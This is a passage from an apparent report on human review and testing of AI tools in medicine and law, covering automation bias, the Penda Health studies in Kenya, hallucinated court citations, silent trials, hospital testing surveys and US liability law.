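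All three views of responsibility depend on how well people review a model's output. If the deployer must answer for a triage tool, the nurse using it is often the last safeguard. If responsibility follows control, the nurse's share depends on whether she could have noticed the mistake. Even a certified, purpose-built model will make some mistakes that a person has to catch.

### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

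Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error it causes. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice. For example, a nurse reads a message about jaw pain, sees that the tool has labeled it "routine" and moves on. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the tool didn't flag it.

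People can also reject good advice, often because false alarms have taught them to ignore a tool. Suppose a model is wrong in a share *m* of cases. The reviewer corrects a share *c* of its mistakes but replaces a share *r* of its correct answers with wrong ones. The share of final decisions that are wrong is then

*m*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *m*)*r*

Suppose a model mislabels 4% of a clinic's messages, and a nurse who reviews the labels corrects half of those errors but changes 3% of the correct labels to wrong ones. Her review raises the error rate from 4% to 4.9%, because she sees 24 times as many correct labels as wrong ones.

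### The record review in Kenya

Some of the best evidence from routine care comes from Penda Health, a private network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. In 2024 Penda added a button to its records software that clinicians could press to send their notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o and get advice.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a physician panel's review of 1,469 records from July to September 2024. The model's advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of them, but 115 records (7.8%) contained a harmful recommendation, most often an unsuitable medicine. The panel considered 37 of these a major safety concern. Clinicians appeared to adopt 25 of the 115 harmful recommendations fully and 42 partly, so 67 reached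 the final notes. Follow-up found no patient who had come to harm as a result.

Clinicians also kept to a risky plan of their own in 420 records, and in 362 of those the model had given helpful guidance. Agweyu and colleagues calculate that clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice.

When the researchers audited the major cases, they found that most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician can "adopt" that kind of advice by doing nothing, whereas adopting beneficial advice means changing the plan. This difference may explain these percentages more simply than a preference for bad advice would. The ratings also depended partly on judgement, and one evaluator contributed 10 of the 37 major cases.

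The clinicians themselves reported few problems. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians rated 31% of the tool's responses and gave 99.5% of those a thumbs-up. Although the ratings cover a longer period and more kinds of request than the panel's review, a vendor that relied on users' complaints would probably have learned of few of the harmful recommendations.

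### The randomised trial in Kenya

A later version of the tool ran automatically during each consultation and marked its advice green, yellow or red. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and having a diagnosis missed.

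Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. The odds of failure are the number of failures divided by the number of non-failures, so the raw odds ratio is

(102 / 4,591) / (94 / 4,560) ≈ 1.08

A ratio above 1 counts against the tool. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, however, the ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which favours the tool. The invented figures below show how adjustment can reverse the direction of a result.

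| Treatment failures | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

With the tool, the failure rate is a quarter lower at each clinic but higher overall, because most patients in the tool group went to the clinic where treatment fails more often. The real trial had this kind of imbalance. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the tool group and 401 in the other, while the Pipeline clinic had 90 and 585. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool.

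The adjusted ratio doesn't show that the tool works, since its confidence interval includes 1. The results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts, which the tool raised when it classified something in the notes as wrong or harmful. The panel rated the advice safe or mostly safe in 918 cases and unsafe to some degree in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered 716 of these decisions unjustified. At least 634 of the 716 concerned advice rated safe or mostly safe, because only 82 alerts had any other rating. Clinicians therefore probably ignored good advice more often than they followed bad advice. However, a written record may omit a clinician's reason for disregarding an alert, such as the patient being unable to afford a test.

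The trial had limited power to detect harm. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, and they estimate that detecting modest differences in deaths or hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. If the tool caused one death per 5,000 patients, there would be a 39% chance of no such death among the 4,693 patients in the tool group. A single extra death would also be hard to distinguish from the six in the trial that had other causes. The trial would not have counted harms that appeared after 14 days. Results might also differ in rural or public clinics that lack Penda's regular audits.

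### Experiments with wrong advice

Researchers can measure automation bias more directly by deliberately giving people wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly.

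Training people to use AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed a 20-hour AI course. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points.

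These experiments contain far more mistakes than a good tool would make. A reviewer who sees one mistake a week may be less alert than a doctor in an experiment who sees three in an hour, so the results could understate the problem as well as overstate it.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied mistakes that a model made on its own. They asked 46 physicians to answer multiple-choice questions about skin disease, then showed them the answer and sources that a tool called CORA gave and let them change their answers. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

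The published counts also show how well the physicians reviewed CORA's answers. CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The physicians were right in 48 of those 92 before seeing its answer, but in only 31 afterwards. They also gave a wrong final answer in 67 of the 644 decisions in which CORA was right. In the formula above, *m* is 12.5%, *c* is 34% and *r* is 10%, so 17.4% of final answers were wrong, compared with 12.5% for CORA alone.

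*AI Consilium* (2026) describes three randomised trials in which doctors with a language model did not clearly outperform the model alone. An essay in the medical journal JAMA, summarised by Medical Economics, argues that when AI consistently outperforms people, it also outperforms people working with it. That may be true of written cases, which already contain the relevant facts, but in a clinic somebody has to examine the patient and decide what to write down.

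Some of what looks like automation bias is people independently making the same mistakes as the model. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors held 260 consultations with simulated patients. The software always generated suggestions but showed them in only some consultations. When its leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 56% of the time if the doctor could see it and 39% of the time if not. Seeing the suggestion therefore accounts for at most 17 percentage points of the agreement, and even that difference could be due to chance. Overall, the software raised diagnostic accuracy from 62% to 75%. One of the researchers is affiliated with the software's vendor.

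### Invented citations in court

Lawyers have an easier task than doctors in one respect, since anyone with access to a legal database can look up whether a case exists, but many lawyers still don't. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of court decisions involving such material. It contained 149 cases in June 2025, according to eDiscovery Today (2025), and 2,184 on October 12, 2026, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the legal technology vendor Vaquill.

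The total can't be used to work out how often lawyers fail to check, because it leaves out inventions that nobody noticed and doesn't include the number of filings that used AI. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) also notes that most cases involve people representing themselves. But professionals make the same mistake. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. In one, a barrister in a $21 million dispute between oil companies relied on a ruling that an AI had invented. The blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026) quotes a Guardian report that a senior prosecutor cited an imaginary case to the High Court, apparently after reading an AI answer to an internet search.

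Lawyers whose filings contain AI-generated errors can face severe sanctions. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge ended a case because of false citations and ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them. In Canada, a tribunal ordered a lawyer to pay $31,150 in costs, which an expert quoted in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) called the highest such figure in the country. Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* reports that a Florida appeals court fined a lawyer whose filings contained at least 46 hallucinations and referred him to the state bar.

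A model's false description of a real case is harder to notice than an invented case. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who filed false quotations from real decisions. When told of the problem, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally and did not sanction the firm.

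People still need to check the output of specialised software. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which legal research tools that retrieve real documents still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

### Confidence displays, first opinions and selective alerts

Showing reviewers how far to trust each answer can help them catch mistakes. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors received advice from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, with errors inserted into the advice for three. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a numerical rating and traffic light based on the average judgement of three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

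This is promising, but other models may detect errors inserted by researchers more easily than natural ones. If all the models make the same mistake, the display will show a green light beside a wrong answer.

Sources can have the same effect. When CORA was wrong, physicians abandoned a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a source supported CORA, and in two of the 25 where they saw no support. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations tend to reduce over-reliance when they make an answer much easier to check than to work out. A link to the exact paragraph of a court judgment might do that, but a list of medical articles that a doctor has no time to read probably wouldn't.

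Another approach is to make people record their own opinion before they see the model's. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance, but the physicians in the CORA study answered first and still dropped 17 of 48 correct answers when the tool disagreed. In a trial described by *AI Consilium*, doctors who saw the AI's opinion did better than those with conventional resources, whether they saw it before or after forming their own. Recording an opinion first also takes time, so a clinic that bought a triage tool to save its nurses from reading every message would lose much of the benefit.

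Selective alerts send reviewers only the cases that seem to need attention most. In the earlier triage example, the tool labelled 830 of 1,000 messages "routine", and 20 of those were urgent. A nurse who read all 830 would find one mistake in about every 41 messages. If the 100 labels with the lowest confidence included 15 of the 20 mistakes, she could read only those 100 messages and find one mistake in about every seven, but nobody would check the other five urgent messages.

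Letting clinicians decide when to ask for advice is another form of selection, but Obong'o and colleagues warn that overconfident clinicians will ask too rarely. A well-timed alert also doesn't ensure that a busy clinician will act on it. The later version of Penda's tool ran automatically and reserved red alerts for critical concerns, yet the panel thought clinicians had mishandled most of the red alerts it reviewed.

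Software can catch some mistakes. Hicks's organisation, the Free Law Project, provides free tools that compare AI-written legal work with court records. A law firm could run every filing through such a tool, which would find invented cases even if a tired lawyer missed them. Somebody would still have to read the real cases to check whether they supported the argument.

### The moral crumple zone

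The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people who supervise automated systems often take the blame for failures they could do little to prevent. She calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. In her account, blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and the organisations behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

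A nurse who approves hundreds of labels a day could be in this position. If she misses one urgent message, the clinic can say that a qualified person reviewed it, even if she had ten seconds and no way of knowing which labels were doubtful. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) advises clinicians to avoid tools that transfer liability to them without giving them meaningful control, unless formal evidence and governance support the tools' use. The experiments strengthen Elish's argument, because if trained doctors predictably follow some wrong advice, an organisation that relies on their review can foresee that some mistakes will reach patients.

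Reviewers can still be to blame for mistakes they miss. A lawyer who files a brief with a false citation, for example, could easily have prevented the mistake by looking up the case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accountability among the factors that seem to affect automation bias, so holding reviewers accountable may also make them check more carefully. Legal liability aside, how much blame a reviewer deserves depends on whether she had the time, information and authority to catch the mistake.

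Some courts consider a lawyer's circumstances when deciding whether to impose sanctions for AI errors. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which the judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules over AI-generated citations but sanctioned only two. The third had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors anyway.

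### Measuring how well people review

To settle the question, researchers would have to measure how many of a model's naturally occurring mistakes reviewers correct during ordinary work, and how many of its correct answers they replace with wrong ones. They could randomly assign clinicians to see the model's advice immediately, to see it after recording their own decision, or not to see it at all. The software would store all the advice, including advice the clinicians never saw, and independent experts would decide on the right course of action without knowing the model's advice or the clinician's decision. Researchers could then use the group without advice to learn which mistakes clinicians make anyway, and use the stored advice to learn how the model would have done alone.

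Such a study would have to be large. If 4% of the advice is unsafe, 1,000 pieces contain only 40 unsafe ones. If reviewers caught half of those, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points either way. Reducing the margin to five points would take nearly 10,000 pieces in each group that sees the advice. The researchers should also vary the workload, since a nurse may catch mistakes at 20 messages an hour that she would miss at 100. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) argues that measures such as trust and reliance often fail to capture when AI is useful to clinicians, so the study should also follow what happens to patients.

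Similar studies could test loan officers and recruiters. If reviewers with normal workloads caught nearly all serious mistakes and rarely made good advice worse, usage policies could reasonably rely on them. If they caught only a third, as in the CORA study, a deployer would need to know that the model was accurate enough to use even if the reviewer caught none of its mistakes.

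## Whether deployers can test models, and whether they do

If reviewers miss some of a model's mistakes, a deployer needs to know how many the model makes. To find out, the deployer has to run the model on cases with known answers, and a small organisation may not see enough such cases.

### How many cases a test needs

In the example clinic's test of 1,000 messages, the triage tool caught 80 of the 100 urgent ones. Another 100 urgent messages might have given 74 or 87. If the tool catches a share *p* of urgent messages in the long run, its score on a sample of *n* varies around *p* with a standard deviation of

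√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

About 95% of scores fall within 1.96 standard deviations of *p*. For 100 messages that is eight points either way, so the tool's true sensitivity could easily be 72% or 88%. To find the sample that gives a chosen margin *d*, set *d* equal to 1.96 standard deviations and solve for *n*:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

For a sensitivity of 0.80 and a margin of 0.05, this gives 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or about 246. All 246 must be patients with the condition, because sensitivity is measured only on them. If 4% of a hospital's patients develop sepsis, the hospital needs about 246 / 0.04 = 6,150 patients. A small hospital with 1,000 admissions a year would take more than six years to admit that many, and the vendor might well replace the model before then.

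Someone also has to determine which patients actually had sepsis. At ten minutes a record, reviewing 6,150 records would take 1,025 hours. Using billing codes would be quicker, but they can be misleading, as Epic's first sepsis model showed.

Checking for bias takes even more cases. The difference between two groups' scores varies more than either score does, so measuring it to within five points takes 492 true cases from each group. At 4% incidence, finding that many cases takes 24,600 patients in total.

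Rare failures need a different calculation. Suppose a hospital wants to show that its AI scribe invents a drug in fewer than one note in 1,000. As in the earlier calculation for certification, the chance of *n* notes without a failure is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, where *f* is the true failure rate. For 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5% when *f* is 0.001, so

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *f*) ≈ 3 / *f*

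The hospital therefore needs about 3,000 notes with no invented drugs. Checking each note against a 15-minute recording would take a reviewer 750 hours. Even a scribe that invents a drug in only one note in 10,000 would have a 26% chance of failing the test. A hospital that decided in advance to allow one such error would need about 4,740 notes.

Much smaller tests can still catch serious faults. If a vendor promises 80% sensitivity, a hospital could run the model on 20 confirmed cases and investigate if it detects 12 or fewer. A model with 80% sensitivity would fail this check only 3% of the time, while one with 40% sensitivity would fail it 98% of the time. The check is poor at finding smaller shortfalls, since a model with 70% sensitivity would fail only 23% of the time.

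### Silent trials

A silent trial, the "silent mode" step of local validation described earlier, runs a model on current patients without affecting their care. It can reveal problems that a test on past records would miss. According to *DEPLOYR*, it lets data scientists check that the right data reach the model, and it can expose a badly chosen set of test patients. For example, a test on old records might leave out everyone who was transferred the next day, but when the model is in use, no one can yet tell who those patients will be.

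*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that nearly went wrong in this way. The model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on held-out images from the original collection, but fell to 0.50, no better than guessing, in a silent trial in Toronto from August to December 2020. The model flagged every kidney in the trial, so its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity was zero.

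The team first suspected a difference in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and more often had the obstruction on the right side. Adjusting for age and side raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format, since the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs before giving them to the model, the AUROC rose to 0.84. The team then retrained the model on both sets of images, and in a second silent trial its AUROC was 0.92.

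A hospital could have noticed this fault by testing the model on ten unobstructed kidneys. The original test had found a specificity of 69%, and if that still held, the model would have flagged all ten only about once in 120,000 attempts.

But five months was too short for precise results. The first trial produced 136 observations of obstructed kidneys, well below 246. These came from only 45 children, so many of them were repeat scans. Kwong and colleagues also checked the final model for bias and reported 100% sensitivity for girls, but from only six observations. A model that detects only 61% of obstructed kidneys would detect all six about 5% of the time.

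Published silent trials vary widely in quality. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 from 2015 to 2025. Most reported measures such as the AUROC, but far fewer described checking the model's output against the patient's actual condition in the clinic. There are no formal guidelines for such trials. Melissa McCradden, who leads a project to write some, wants hospitals to be required to run a silent trial before adopting an AI tool, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

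### What hospitals report

The best national figures come from the American Hospital Association's annual technology survey. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of hospitals that used machine learning or other predictive models. The share that had checked all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 62.6% in 2023 to 70.7% in 2024, and the share that had checked all or most for bias rose from 45% to 56.9%. In 2024, 58.1% monitored all or most of their models after putting them into use.

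These figures cover models that hospitals developed themselves as well as models they bought. Of the hospitals that used predictive models, half had developed some of their own and 80% used models from the company that supplied their records software, according to ONC, the US government's health technology office. The table gives ONC's figures for the share of each type of hospital that tested or monitored all or most of its models in 2024.

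| | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| 400 beds or more | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |

Whether a hospital tests its models depends less on its size than on whether it belongs to a hospital system. The gap in accuracy testing between independent and system hospitals grew from 22 percentage points in 2023 to 35 in 2024. System hospitals may test more because one team of analysts can test a model for every hospital in the system.

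Another possible explanation is the survey's wording. It covered models evaluated "using data from your hospital or health system", so a hospital could answer "all models" even if its parent system had tested them only at another site. Epic's sepsis model performed very differently at hospitals within the same network, so some of these tests may be poor evidence of how the models perform at the hospital that reported them.

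Self-reports also can't show how good a test was. A hospital that tested a sepsis model on ten true cases, with a margin of error of 25 percentage points, could give the same answer as one that tested it on 1,000. Self-reports don't show whether anyone changed or withdrew a model because of the results, either.

Although the survey usually goes to the chief information officer, 15% of respondents didn't know whether their hospital had tested its models for accuracy, and 21% didn't know whether it had tested them for bias. Huang and colleagues report that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1% to 16.8% in a year. Those hospitals would struggle to report a fault to the right company.

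About half of hospitals did not respond to the survey in 2024, and small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to respond. The published percentages are weighted so that responses from similar hospitals count for more, to make up for those missing. But weighting can't correct for hospitals being more willing to respond if they have testing to report, so the true rates may be lower. The survey is better evidence of trends and of differences between hospitals than of the rates themselves, as long as all types of hospital exaggerate about equally.

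### Testing generative tools

*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, most often to write notes from consultations. Of those hospitals, 85% used tools from third parties. The share of hospitals using generative AI built into their records software nearly doubled in a year, from about 32% in 2024 to 61% in 2025.

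Richwine and colleagues report which generative tools hospitals use and who made them, but not how many hospitals tested them. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) provides indirect evidence by comparing early use of generative AI with how thoroughly hospitals tested their predictive models. The comparison covers three practices, each for most or all models: checking accuracy, checking for bias and monitoring after launch.

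| Practices in place | Share of hospitals | Already used generative AI in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.6% | 28.2% |
| One | 9.7% | 61.1% |
| Two | 11.0% | 55.0% |
| All three | 46.7% | 40.2% |

Multiplying the two columns shows that about 23% of the early users in this group had none of the three practices. Hospitals with all three were equally likely to have started already or to be planning to start within a year. Careful hospitals may take longer to start, or they may have been waiting for their vendors.

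Everson and colleagues think experience with predictive models should help hospitals monitor generative ones, but they note that methods for testing generative tools are still developing. A consultation note written by an AI scribe can mislead by what it leaves out, but a hospital could at least count serious errors in a sample of notes. It would need recordings of the consultations to check the notes against, and some scribes delete the recordings by default.

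### Evidence from outside hospitals

There is less evidence from other fields. *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech* (Hopkins and Booth, 2021) draws on interviews with 17 people, mostly at startups and other companies with limited resources, and one in a city government. A pet-care startup found that its model sometimes got unpredictably worse when retrained on new data. Larger companies often train several copies and use the best, but the startup couldn't afford to. Hopkins and Booth also describe a tendency to leave responsibility to downstream users and experts. If a vendor does this because it lacks the money to test, its customers may be no more able to test the model themselves. The study has too few interviews to show how common the problem is.

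Arshid and colleagues also looked for safeguards in the public code discussed earlier. They had searched GitHub, a website where programmers share code, using 16 keywords based on the EU AI Act's descriptions of high-risk systems, such as healthcare, finance and drones. The search found 12,523 projects. They kept the 173 that used a popular software library for running pre-trained models, and read the code by hand. Of the 45 projects in which a model's output drove decisions, 16 were in healthcare, nine in autonomous driving and five in finance.

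Only nine of the 45 projects had a human step, but 40 processed the model's output in some way before using it. The other five used it as it was. Processing is not necessarily a safeguard. The most common kind, in 13 projects, put the answer into a format the program could read. This helps a triage tool recognise the word "routine" but doesn't show that the label is right. Eleven projects applied experts' rules, such as one against prescribing incompatible drugs together, and seven acted only when the model's confidence was high enough. Others revised the output repeatedly or compared answers from several models. The study did not measure whether anyone had tested the models on local cases.

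Arshid and colleagues found potential breaches of models' terms in 25 projects. They write that all the breaches involved proprietary models, but their table lists 32 pairings of a project with a model family, and 13 of those involve open-weight families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek). The terms they quote for Qwen come from its chat service and may not apply to someone who downloaded the weights, so the figure of 25 is uncertain.

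A larger limitation is that the code comes from public repositories and may not be in use. Some projects may be student exercises or demonstrations that never affected anyone. A keyword such as "agriculture" also doesn't establish that a project is high-stakes. The study shows that programmers often publish code without a human step, but it doesn't show how often banks or hospitals run such code.

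### Shared testing services

Small deployers could share the work of testing. If twenty hospitals each admitted 1,000 patients a year and 4% of those patients had sepsis, together they would see 246 cases in less than four months. *Hospital market concentration and hospital adoption of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (Chen and Yan, 2026) recommends studying whether shared expertise, including help with testing and monitoring, would benefit hospitals with fewer resources.

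The most ambitious US plan for shared testing failed. In late 2023, leaders of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit group of hospitals and technology companies, proposed a national network of "assurance labs" to test medical AI independently. Its chief executive, Brian Anderson, spoke of about 30 labs serving different regions and populations. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* reports that members were still asking at an October 2024 meeting who would pay for the tests and how poorer hospitals would get the results. CHAI abandoned the plan in early 2025.

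Anderson said hospitals turned out to be more interested in monitoring models already in use than in testing them before purchase. One of the country's best-resourced hospitals told him it spent millions of dollars a year overseeing a handful of models. CHAI began promoting companies that help hospitals manage their AI tools. One of these, Signal1, describes hospitals going from 50 tools to 100 and then 300. If each of 300 tools needed the 1,025 hours of record review calculated above, a hospital would need more than 150 full-time reviewers for a year. Most tools don't need such a thorough test, but someone has to identify the ones that do.

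The assurance labs also had political opponents. Critics thought large technology companies in CHAI could use the labs to keep out smaller competitors. In October 2025, two senior US health officials wrote that they would not "force taxpayers to fund assurance labs".

Smaller services did open. The company BeeKeeper AI tests vendors' heart-failure models on patient data from two medical schools, in a secure system. A test could take as little as a week if all goes well, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms*. The American Heart Association offers independent evaluations of heart and stroke models with the data company Dandelion Health. Dandelion can test a model on data similar to that of a hospital system the vendor hopes to sell to, according to Fierce Healthcare's *HLTH25*.

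Few results from these services are public. In July 2026 the vendor Ultromics (2026) announced that, in an evaluation by the Heart Association's lab, its software could identify one type of heart failure up to nine months earlier than standard care. Nine months was the best case, and the evaluation used existing patient data, so it doesn't show that patients would benefit. A hospital would also want to see the results of products that did badly, but vendors have little reason to announce those.

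Biomedical researchers have similar problems when they test AI on their own. After pilots on its own research projects, NIH (2026) reported that investigators lacked standard methods, often relied on custom in-house tools, and spent a lot of time on costly or duplicated resources. It recommended a shared lab, which would serve researchers but would not directly help a hospital choose a product.

Even a shared lab for hospitals couldn't replace local tests. The lab could have measured the Toronto kidney model's accuracy on JPEG images without discovering that a particular hospital stored its scans in another format. A small hospital could start with the lab's result, then run the 20-case check described above and count false alarms. At 4% incidence, finding 20 cases would take about 500 patients, or six months of admissions there.

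### Auditing the tests

The review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in routine use. An audit could provide that evidence and show whether deployers test models well enough, which another survey would not settle. Auditors would visit 100 independent hospitals and 100 that belong to hospital systems, pick one purchased model at random at each, and ask for the records of its latest test. They would note how many true cases the test included, whose patients they were, which version of the model the hospital tested and what the hospital did about the results. With groups of this size, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points, small enough to confirm a gap as large as the one in the survey. Auditors could do the same at banks and recruitment firms.

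The researchers would then run their own silent trial of each model to find out whether the hospitals' tests had missed serious faults. They could also randomly offer half of the small independent hospitals a shared lab's results and an analyst's support for a local check, to learn whether help improves their testing. If the hospitals that got help found most of the serious faults, cost would be the main obstacle, and shared funding could make local testing a realistic duty for small deployers. If those hospitals still missed most of the faults, vendors or developers would have to do much more of the testing at each site.

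## Who bears the loss under current law and contracts

When neither testing nor human review catches a model's mistake, someone may be injured and ask for compensation. Suppose a patient writes to the example clinic about a tight chest and an aching jaw. The triage tool labels her message "routine", and a nurse reads it the next morning. By then a heart attack has permanently damaged her heart. Her treatment, lost earnings and pain come to $2 million. A small vendor built the tool on a large developer's model, which the tool calls through an API.

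The patient could try to claim from the clinic, the vendor or the developer, but she would have to prove different things against each. The contracts between the three would then affect who ends up paying.

### Negligence and malpractice in the United States

To win a negligence claim, the patient must show that a defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused her injury. Malpractice is negligence by a professional, so a court would compare the nurse's conduct with that of a competent nurse in the same position. The clinic is generally liable for its employees' negligence at work. It can also be negligent itself, for instance by never testing the tool or giving the nurse no time to check its labels.

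In most US states, healthcare providers are "the liable party should something go wrong with a patient", whether or not AI is involved, according to Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI. In *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*, Tanner (2026) quotes him describing a "standoff" between hospitals and leading AI developers over who will control AI agents and be responsible for them. Doctors may also worry about liability for ignoring a good tool. In an issue brief on state legislation, the AMA (2024) asked what liability physicians face for the "use or non-use" of AI.

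American courts sometimes treat reasonable care as a comparison of costs, which Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A defendant who skips a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *L* is the size of the loss, and *P* is the reduction in the chance of that loss. If a silent trial costs $30,000 and cuts the chance of a $2 million injury by four percentage points, its expected benefit is $80,000, and a clinic that skips it is negligent. If the trial cuts the chance by only one point, the benefit is $20,000. The clinic may then reasonably skip it, and a patient who is injured anyway has no claim on this ground. Courts rarely have figures this precise, but the formula shows why the clinic can cause an injury without having to pay for it.

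Negligence also requires that the harm be foreseeable. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* cites an argument by the legal scholar Andrew Selbst that many AI errors fail this test unless people can see how the system works. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, reply that only the *kind* of harm must be foreseeable, not exactly how it would happen. Their argument seems stronger for a triage tool, because although the clinic couldn't have predicted which message the model would misread, anyone who sorts patients with a fallible tool can foresee that it will miss an emergency.

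The patient must also prove that the delay caused or worsened the injury. If the damage was complete before a nurse could have replied to a correctly labelled message, the wrong label didn't cause it.

An injured patient may find it harder to win against the vendor or developer, because a court might decide that the clinician's judgement came between the software and the injury. Bettelheim mentions a wrongful death case that reached the Alabama Supreme Court over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer was not liable, because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Other states' courts don't have to follow Alabama's, but the case shows that a contract the patient never signed can weaken her claim.

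### Whether the model is a product

Under strict product liability, a manufacturer or seller pays for injuries caused by a defective product, even if it took every reasonable precaution. The patient must prove the defect, and in many states she must also show that a safer design was practical. Another model that handled the same messages better at a similar price might be good evidence of such a design.

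Someone bringing a product liability claim over a machine learning tool would first have to persuade the court that the tool is a product. US courts have often treated software as a service and have been reluctant to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim from two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms.

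*Garcia v. Character Technologies* tested how this applies to a language model. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge held that the app was a product for claims arising from defects in the app, but not for claims arising from ideas or expressions within it. Because the ruling only decided whether the case could continue, it did not establish that the app was defective. It also did not hold that a model's outputs are products. The judge allowed a claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component. A patient harmed by a tool built on another company's model would need the same argument against the model's developer. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided these questions.

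The injured patient could argue that her complaint is about the design of a sorting machine rather than any idea in its output. This argument might work better for a tool that labels cases "urgent" or "routine" than for one that writes medical advice, because a defect in the latter is harder to separate from the words.

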